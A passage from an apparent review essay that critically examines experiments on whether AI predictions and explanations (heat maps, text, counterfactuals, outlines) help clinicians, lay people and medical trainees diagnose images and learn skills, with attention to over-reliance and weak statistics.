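Once everyone had seen both the images and the AI's suggestions, the order in which they had seen them made no significant difference to average accuracy. Lay people were 0.5 points more accurate in the human-first groups than in the AI-first groups, while physicians were 2 points less accurate in the human-first groups. When the AI-first groups reconsidered their answers with the AI's output hidden, lay people's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

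The evidence for anchoring comes mainly from the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, this share averaged 8.4 points higher when the AI's output came first, but the difference wasn't significant for any of the four displays. Among physicians, text produced the largest increase, 19 points. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that text shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians. After adjustment for other differences, the increase was 12.1 points (p = 0.150), so chance could explain it. When physicians saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference to the share who were deferential.

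Asking for the clinician's own diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, because the hospital needs a record of her first opinion to measure over-reliance. But it takes more of her time, and this trial gives little reason to expect that it improves diagnoses. Zewe describes another option, in which the AI suggests other conditions to consider after the user gives a diagnosis, but none of the eight groups used it.

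### Radiologists and other physicians reading X-rays

The physicians in the dermatology trial were experts in medicine but not in skin disease. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) separated these two kinds of expertise in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. All the participants worked in the United States or Canada and did the same task.

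Each physician reviewed eight patients. For each patient, they saw a short history, an X-ray and written advice that gave the findings and a diagnosis. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray also marked the area that had led to the diagnosis. The patients with arrows varied at random between physicians. A radiologist wrote all of the advice and placed the arrows, but some physicians believed that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The analysis covers six of the patients, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

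The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians who aren't experts in the task benefit from explained advice, and they contrast these physicians with the radiologists.

The data can't establish this contrast, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points for the two gains. The difference between the gains is 5.66 − 3.41 = 2.25 points, with a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.2²), or about 3.6. If the arrows helped both groups equally, about half of such studies would still show a difference at least this large.

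The radiologists also had less room to improve. They were right 88% of the time even without arrows and when they thought the advice came from a colleague. On the hardest patient, the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. Gaube and colleagues mention the limited room to improve as one possible explanation. Another is that a radiologist who has read the written findings already knows where to look.

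Gaube and colleagues gave physicians only correct advice, to test an ideal case, and counted a physician as accurate if she agreed with it. The study therefore measured the gain g in the net-effect formula but not the loss l. An arrow that made physicians agree with any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. In their earlier experiment with the same patients, participants had often failed to reject wrong advice.

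The arrows also came from someone who knew the diagnosis, so they can show how much a well-placed mark helps people with different training. This gives a useful upper limit for heat maps from real classifiers, which will sometimes mark the wrong place and may be much harder to read.

### Do experts and novices need different explanations?

Some of these results fit Finzel's proposal that novices need more detail than experts. Text, the most detailed explanation in the dermatology trial, changed lay people's answers most and had the lowest averages among physicians. When the AI was right and its explanation was of high quality, physicians gained far more from heat maps than from text. But that estimate, 60 points with a confidence interval from 29 to 91, is so large and so uncertain that it probably rests on very few cases. (The supplement's text also misdescribes the heat-map result as negative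 in one place.)

Other results make it hard to accept a general rule that clinicians do best without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists, who are experts in exactly this task, did better with fuller explanations than with predictions alone. Individual results varied, though. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experienced radiologists also benefited from heat maps in Senoner and colleagues' study.

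Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. Xu and colleagues treat primary care physicians as the experienced group, while Gaube and colleagues would class them as non-experts in a dermatology task. The physicians' unaided accuracy of 11.5% suggests that "non-expert" is the better label. Finzel proposes that people who know so little about the images should benefit from detail, but the physicians seemed to benefit least from text. Either her proposal is wrong about such physicians, or the text gave them details they didn't trust, or the difference was due to chance.

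To show that experts and novices need different explanations, a study would have to find that the best display for one group isn't the best for the other on the same task. Xu and colleagues could test this, since their students and physicians saw the same four displays, but the preprint doesn't report such a test. The test would have little power anyway. If the students' scores varied about as much as the physicians', the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more between the groups in the effect of text compared with the prediction alone. To detect a difference of 8 points, it would have needed more than seven times as many participants.

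Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend different designs for different users. For the public, they suggest stating the AI's uncertainty and perhaps showing similar cases instead of text, because comparing images requires more thought. For clinicians, they suggest a brief reason in routine cases and more evidence when the clinician disagrees with the AI. These ideas are reasonable, but the trial didn't test displays that adapt to the user. The advantage of similar cases is also uncertain. With similar cases, lay people lost 4 points less than with text when the AI was wrong and gained 2.5 points less when it was right, but neither difference was significant.

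The trials better support the more modest conclusion that people who know less about a task are more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, and that fluent text probably makes this worse for lay people. Anyone who shows explanations to beginners should therefore worry more about cases where the model is wrong. This doesn't mean that experts need less explanation, and it doesn't settle what novices need, because Finzel wants novices to get fuller explanations so that they can become competent, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues tested what participants had learned.

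## Experiments on learning, with volunteers and medical trainees

Researchers have to remove explanations before the final test to find out whether people learned from them. In earlier experiments of this kind, online workers and students learned to identify butterflies, birds, Chinese characters and, in one case, diseased retinas. The participants in more recent experiments were medical trainees.

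### A program that models its learner

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) presents EXPLAIN, a program that chooses the images a learner sees and highlights part of each one. It bases its choices on an estimate of what the learner currently believes. Her possible beliefs are represented as 100 hypotheses, each of them a rule for sorting images. In words, a rule might be "orange butterflies are monarchs", but the actual hypotheses are formulas applied to features that a neural network extracts.

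The model assumes that the learner starts with a hypothesis picked at random. She sees an image, answers as her hypothesis implies and then finds out the right answer. If she was right, she keeps the hypothesis. If she was wrong, she switches to another at random, with a preference for those that have done well so far. The program tracks this with a weight for each hypothesis h. Whenever h gets an image x wrong, the program multiplies its weight by

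P(y | h, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · h(x) · y))

where y is the right answer (1 or −1), h(x) is the score that the hypothesis gives the image, and α is how consistently the learner acts on her beliefs. Mac Aodha and colleagues set α to 0.5. A hypothesis that gives a score of 2 when the right answer is −1 keeps 27% of its weight, while one that gives a score of only 0.1 keeps 49%. The modelled learner therefore never rules anything out completely, which is realistic.

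To pick the next image, the program tries out every image it hasn't shown yet. It looks for the one that would leave the smallest value of

remaining error = Σ weight(h) × error rate(h)

Suppose there are three equally weighted hypotheses, with error rates of 0%, 10% and 40%. The weighted sum of their error rates starts at 16.7%. An image that contradicts only the worst hypothesis cuts that hypothesis's weight to 27% of its earlier value and lowers the sum to 6.9%. An image that contradicts only the middle hypothesis lowers the sum to 14.2%, so the program shows the first image.

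All of this comes from an earlier program, STRICT. EXPLAIN adds a preference for typical images and for images with clear highlighting. It measures how hard a heat map is to read by its entropy:

difficulty = −(1/J) Σ e(j) log e(j)

where J is the number of pixels and e(j) is the brightness of the heat map at pixel j, from 0 to 1. A fully lit or fully dark pixel adds nothing to the sum, and a half-lit one adds 0.35. A small bright patch on a dark background counts as easy, and a grey haze counts as hard.

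The model leaves out the most obvious way a highlight could teach. If the white spots on a queen butterfly's wing are highlighted, a real learner can drop every rule about other features. In the published formula, the terms for clarity and typicality multiply the weights of all hypotheses equally, wherever the highlight falls. These terms affect which image the program picks, but the modelled learner never uses what the highlight shows. The experiment is needed to find out whether real learners do.

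### Butterflies, retinas and Chinese characters

The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 40 took each version of each lesson. They chose a category for each of 20 teaching images and saw the correct answer after each choice. In the versions with explanations, the screen also alternated every half second between the image and a heat map for the correct category. The test had 20 new images and gave no feedback.

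| Accuracy on the test | Random images | Random images with heat maps | Images chosen by STRICT | Images chosen by EXPLAIN, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans (3 diagnoses) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Comparing the first two columns is the best test of explanations, because only the heat map differs between them. Michie's criterion requires this comparison. The heat maps added 2.1 points for butterflies, 11.5 for retinal scans and 11.9 for Chinese characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues give no significance tests. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems plausible for a short online test, the standard error of each difference would be about 4.5 points. The two larger gains would then be hard to attribute to chance, but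 the gain for butterflies could easily be due to it.

The retinal result is the most relevant to medicine. Learners had to distinguish normal cross-sectional scans of the retina from those showing macular oedema (a swelling) or fluid under the retina. Mac Aodha and colleagues intended the task to resemble an ophthalmologist's training, but their participants were lay people. A medical student, who already knows the layers of the retina, might gain less from a heat map because she knows where to look, or more because she can name what it marks.

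On the retinal scans, choosing the images well helped about as much as explaining them. STRICT's selection raised accuracy by 13.6 points without any heat maps, though it added only 4.9 points for Chinese characters and nothing for butterflies. Everyone taught by STRICT or EXPLAIN on a given topic saw the same fixed sequence of images, so each figure comes from about 40 people taking a single lesson. The choice of sequence can matter a lot, as it did for the Chinese characters. EXPLAIN's fourth image was the same character as its third but looked very different. Most learners got it wrong, and they later did worse on that character. When the researchers replaced the network's features with people's judgements of which characters looked alike, and scored the clarity of the heat maps by hand, accuracy rose to 65.4%.

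The experiment had no placebo group, so the flickering overlay may have helped partly by holding people's attention. The learners also never saw an explanation of a wrong prediction, so the experiment can't show whether lay people, who tend to follow a model's mistakes when they use it, also pick up those mistakes when they learn from it.

### Telling two birds apart

A heat map marks what counts towards one category, but a learner usually needs to know what distinguishes two. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for showing the difference. It starts with two photographs that the network classifies differently, such as one as a crested auklet and the other as a red-faced cormorant. The network's last convolutional layer represents each photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The program replaces the features of one auklet cell with those of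 one cormorant cell, checks the network's score for "cormorant", and does the same for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs. It keeps the swap that raises the score most and repeats the search until the prediction changes, which takes 5.3 swaps on average for similar species. The display then marks the two regions involved, such as the beaks. These explanations are faithful in at least one sense, because swapping the marked features changes the network's prediction.

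Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student learned to distinguish two bird species, labelled only "Alpha" and "Bravo". The student practised on nine photographs, with an example of each species on the screen, and then classified five more from memory. Feedback appeared only after a mistake during practice. In one version, the student was told only that the answer was wrong. Another version added a Grad-CAM heat map, and the third marked the regions where the two birds differed.

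Average test accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with the counterfactual regions. None of these differences is reliable by the usual standard of 95% confidence. The confidence level was 87% for the advantage of the counterfactual regions over no explanations and 51% for their advantage over Grad-CAM. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study.

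The explanations had little chance to help, because students saw one only after making a mistake. A student who guessed during practice would have seen four or five per session, and a student who learned quickly would have seen fewer. On a test of five photographs, a gain of 7.7 percentage points is about 0.4 more correct answers.

A smaller follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning found a larger difference, with average scores of 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones. The participants did 45 sessions, or 225 test questions. Even if all the answers were independent and split evenly between the two versions, a difference of 10.7 points would not be statistically significant.

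According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), only a handful of papers had tested counterfactual explanations of images on users. At least two later papers adapted the bird lesson, with encouraging results.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) addresses a weakness in the original explanations, which often paired unrelated parts of the two birds. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Across the original explanations, the two marked regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. The later experiment found that people learned more from counterfactuals that match corresponding parts. It compared counterfactual methods with one another, and participants could use only the visual cues that the method being tested had identified. That makes it a good test of which counterfactuals teach best, but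 it can't show whether any of them teaches better than an ordinary photograph.

*SCOUT* (2020) reports a much better comparison. Its learners saw 10 pairs of birds with the distinguishing regions lit and the rest of each photograph darkened. Before the lesson, all of them answered "Don't know" to every question. Afterwards, they answered 95% of 20 questions correctly without highlighting. Learners who took the same kind of lesson with the whole photograph lit scored 77%, and those who saw randomly chosen regions lit, without knowing they were random, scored 60%.

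The random regions were meant as a placebo, but they probably did harm. Darkening most of a photograph can hide the feature a learner needs, which would explain why this group did worse than the group that saw everything. The gain of 35 points over random highlighting therefore exaggerates the benefit. The gain of 18 points over the fully lit photographs is a better estimate, and still a large effect. The random group's worse results also show how much a badly placed highlight could hinder a learner, which matters in medicine because a classifier's heat maps don't always mark the right place.

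### Trainees learning to read lung scans

The largest experiments with medical novices are the two by He and colleagues, with 336 and 240 trainees at a teaching hospital in China. The researchers preregistered both. All trainees attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and CT scans, then a 25-minute video workshop on 10 real cases. The same instructor presented the same cases in every version of the workshop. In the full AI version, each scan also showed the system's green outline of the nodule, its probability of malignancy and the seven measured features. The trainees then classified 30 other scans as benign or malignant and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Half of these nodules were malignant, and a panel of hospital faculty had chosen equal numbers of easy, medium and hard scans.

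The first study varied whether trainees had the AI system in the workshop, during the test, both times or never:

| | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The left-hand column shows learning. Trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop and then worked without it were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had never seen it (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan out of 30. The effect is modest and could be close to zero, but a workshop of 10 cases is very short, and a hospital could repeat it cheaply.

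The improvement was uneven. On malignant nodules, average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, a drop that chance could explain. Since half the scans were malignant, the overall figures imply that accuracy on benign nodules rose from about 57% to 67%. In signal detection terms, the trainees became slightly better at telling the two kinds of nodule apart (d′ rose from about 0.97 to 1.11) and less ready to answer "malignant" (response bias moved from −0.31 to −0.11). Fewer false alarms might be useful to a hospital, but not if the trainees also miss more cancers.

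Learning with the AI also seemed to make trainees better at using it, though the effect wasn't statistically significant. The workshop with AI added 5.8 points when trainees had the system during the test and 3.2 when they didn't, a difference of 2.6 points. He and colleagues mention the larger gain in their abstract.

They also conclude that this training helped trainees judge when to follow the system, but the results support this well only for cases where the AI was right. In those cases, trainees who had used it in the workshop rejected its answer 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the others. When the AI was wrong, both groups rejected its answer about two-thirds of the time.

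He and colleagues' evidence that the trained group rejected more bad advice comes from a second analysis, which counts the AI as predicting "malignant" only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. Under that rule the AI was wrong on 13 scans instead of 5. At least eight of the 13 must be malignant nodules that the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw "80%" on the screen and answered "malignant" would count as overruling a wrong AI, even though she had followed its suggestion. The trained group's higher score on this measure is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

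### Learning from predictions and learning from explanations

The second study included a group whose workshop showed only the outline and the probability of malignancy. Another group had an ordinary workshop but used the full AI system for the first 15 test scans and then lost it. Each group had 80 trainees, and He and colleagues scored them on the last 15 scans, which everyone read without help:

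| Workshop | Scans 1–15 | Accuracy on scans 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 77.8% |
| Outline and probability | No AI | 82.4% |
| No AI | Full AI | 87.7% |

The trainees who had seen only the outline and probability did 4.7 points better than the control group (95% interval 0.7 to 8.6). He and colleagues infer that trainees can learn from scans paired with good probability estimates, much as a neural network learns from labelled images, without a list of the features that matter. The inference is reasonable, and it counts against the assumption that learning from a model requires a detailed explanation.

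They also write that the effect was smaller than with the full version in the first study, and they take this as a sign that removing the features weakens learning. But accuracy rose more with the reduced version (4.7 points) than with the full one (3.2 points). They may have based the claim on a score that adds a trainee's confidence rating for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. Trainees gained 20.5 points on that score with the full version and 12.8 with the reduced one. However, the first total covers 30 scans and the second only 15, so the gain per scan was 0.68 with the full version and 0.86 with the reduced one.

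These results also don't show that the features did harm. The two gains differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Larger samples wouldn't settle the question, because the two studies had different trainees and based their scores on different sets of scans. Their control groups had identical training and no AI, yet one scored 67.8% and the other 77.8%. The difference between the two studies' gains therefore doesn't measure the value of the features.

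One result does favour the full version. He and colleagues measured the gap between each trainee's average confidence and accuracy. In the first study, the workshop with AI reduced this gap from 13.6 points to 10.2. In the second, the gap was about the same with the reduced version (9.6 points) as in the control group (9.3). Perhaps the features help trainees recognise which cases are difficult, but this comparison has the same problem as the one for accuracy.

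The reduced version also included some explanation. Its green outline shows a novice where to look, as a good heat map would, and finding the nodule may be much of what she has to learn. A group given only predictions would see the probability without the outline. The seven features, for their part, may not explain the prediction, because they are measurements of the nodule, and the neural network that estimated malignancy may not have used them.

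He and colleagues don't say whether the workshop instructor gave the trainees the correct diagnoses. If the instructor did, the trainees learned something from the AI beyond what the answers alone could teach. If not, the AI's probabilities may have been the only feedback anyone received, and a list of the diagnoses might have worked as well.

The group that used the AI on the first 15 test scans did best, scoring 9.9 points above the control group. This goes against the common worry that people who get answers from a machine stop learning to find them. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which school pupils did worse at mathematics after losing access to a chatbot that had given them complete solutions. They suggest that a diagnostic system is different because the scan stays on the screen and the trainee still has to make the decision. That may be right, but compared with the reduced-workshop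 group, this group also saw AI output on 15 scans instead of 10, received all the features, and had to commit to a diagnosis each time. The experiment can't show which of these differences produced the extra 5.3 points.

Neither study reports a delayed test of what participants remembered. The trainees went from the workshop to the test scans.

A single trial comparing the labels, predictions and explanations groups described earlier would remove most of these uncertainties, but it would need many more trainees per group than the 80 or 84 here.

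### Errors that trainees share

Trainees who learn from the same model may make the same mistakes. Hospitals often rely on second opinions, which help only if the second doctor doesn't make the same mistake as the first. He and colleagues therefore measured how often trainees in the same group got the same scans wrong.

For each mistake, the researchers counted how many others in the group had also made it. In the first study, the average was 47.1 of the other 83 trainees in the control group and 41.3 in the group that had AI only in the workshop. Nearly half of this drop reflects better accuracy rather than less sharing of mistakes, because the count falls automatically when people make fewer mistakes. If mistakes fell on scans at random, the averages would be about 27 and 24, a drop of about 3.

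A second measure is easier to interpret. He and colleagues formed imaginary committees of three trainees who decide by majority vote. If each member has the same accuracy p and their mistakes are independent, the committee is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For the control group, with p = 0.678, this gives 75.6%. The actual committees reached only 70.5%, because some scans misled two or three members at once. The results for both studies were:

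| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Study 1: full, in workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Study 2: none | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Study 2: reduced, in workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| Study 2: full, on first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

After the AI workshop, committees were 6.4 points less accurate than they would have been if their members had made mistakes independently, compared with 5.1 points in the control group. He and his colleagues conclude that such training makes novices reason more alike. This made little practical difference, however. The workshop raised individuals' accuracy by 3.2 points and committees' by 2.8, so a hospital that relied on committees would still have gained nearly as much as one that relied on individuals.

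The difference is also less certain than it appears. He and colleagues report it as significant at the 1% level, but their test compares 5,000 simulated draws of committees from the same trainees reading the same scans, so more draws would lower the p-value without adding any trainees. The second study offers some support for the difference, because the shortfall was again slightly larger after a workshop with AI (5.8 points) than after one without AI (5.2).

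The group that used the AI on its first 15 test scans had the smallest shortfall, 2.6 points, even though it read the scored scans alone. Its committees improved on individuals by about two-thirds as much as they would have if their members' mistakes had been independent, compared with less than half as much for committees in the control group. He and colleagues suggest that trainees who compare the AI's answer with their own each develop their own way of reading a scan. They didn't measure how anyone reasoned, so this is a guess, though worth testing.

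These measures show whether trainees make the same mistakes as one another. A hospital would also want to know whether trainees make the same mistakes as the AI, which misclassified 5 of the 30 scans. He and colleagues report how trainees handled those five scans with the AI's help, but give no separate score for those who trained with the AI and then read the five scans unaided, although the trial had the data to calculate one.

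### Four rounds of training on fetal clefts

A cleft lip or palate is hard to see on a fetal ultrasound, and trainees get little practice because the condition is rare. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect clefts and ran a pilot study of whether it could also be used to teach. They recruited 12 trainees with up to a year's experience and 12 junior radiologists with one to three years, and randomly assigned half of each group to train with the AI.

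In each of four rounds, participants studied 20 cases and then diagnosed 300 others without help. Both groups saw the correct diagnoses during training. The AI group also saw the system's diagnosis, the type of view in each image, and boxes around structures such as the upper lip and palate. These boxes are closer to a real explanation than the measurements in the lung study, because the system crops the image to the boxed structures and uses those crops in its classification.

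Of the 300 test cases, 200 were the same every time and 100 were new. The AI group's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, repeated cases | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Trainees, new cases | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Junior radiologists, repeated cases | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Junior radiologists, new cases | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

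Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI group consistently did better. Among the junior radiologists it did, with a statistically significant average lead of 1.3 points on new cases (p = 0.01). Among the trainees, who are the novices in this study, the AI group's lead had disappeared by the fourth round. Its lead on new cases averaged 1.4 points over the four rounds, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). The AI may have helped the trainees learn faster at first without changing their final performance, which would still be useful. But with six people in each group, one unusually able trainee could produce an early lead of this size.

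The paper also contains errors that make its results harder to trust. The less accurate pair of groups are the junior radiologists in the methods section but the trainees in the results table. The figures above follow the table, which is more plausible. Several confidence intervals in the table don't contain their averages, apparently because the intervals of two groups were swapped.

Zhang and colleagues describe the repeated cases as a test of retention, but participants had a new lesson before each test, so the scores measure how well people perform while training continues. A test some months after the last round would have measured retention.

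No group saw the AI's diagnoses without the boxes. This matters less here than in the lung study because the system was right on more than 99% of cases in tests, so its diagnoses would mostly have repeated the correct answers that both groups already had. If the AI's output helped, most of the benefit probably came from the boxes or the view labels. A more serious problem is that no group learned from boxes drawn by specialists. Radiologists had already drawn such boxes on the collection that supplied the training cases, so the researchers could have added this group with little extra effort.

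### Feedback on surgical stitches

*Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied a manual skill rather than image reading. The researchers filmed 12 medical students stitching an artificial wound. A program recognised each step, such as passing the needle or tying the knot, and measured how the students turned their hands and how far apart they held their thumb and index finger. For each student, it then selected the three measurements that differed most from the average of five experts.

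Half the students watched short clips of an expert doing those three steps, each with a sentence on how the student's own measurement differed from the expert's. The others watched an expert place a complete stitch. On average, the measurements of students given explained feedback moved closer to the experts' and those of the other students moved further away, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.254). Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups.

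With six students per group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also had no group that received the measurements without an explanation, and none that only practised, so it can't show whether either kind of feedback was better than a few more attempts. The outcome is questionable too, because Gomez and colleagues tested whether students changed the measurements that the program had reported to one group, and a student can match an expert's finger spacing and still tie a bad knot.
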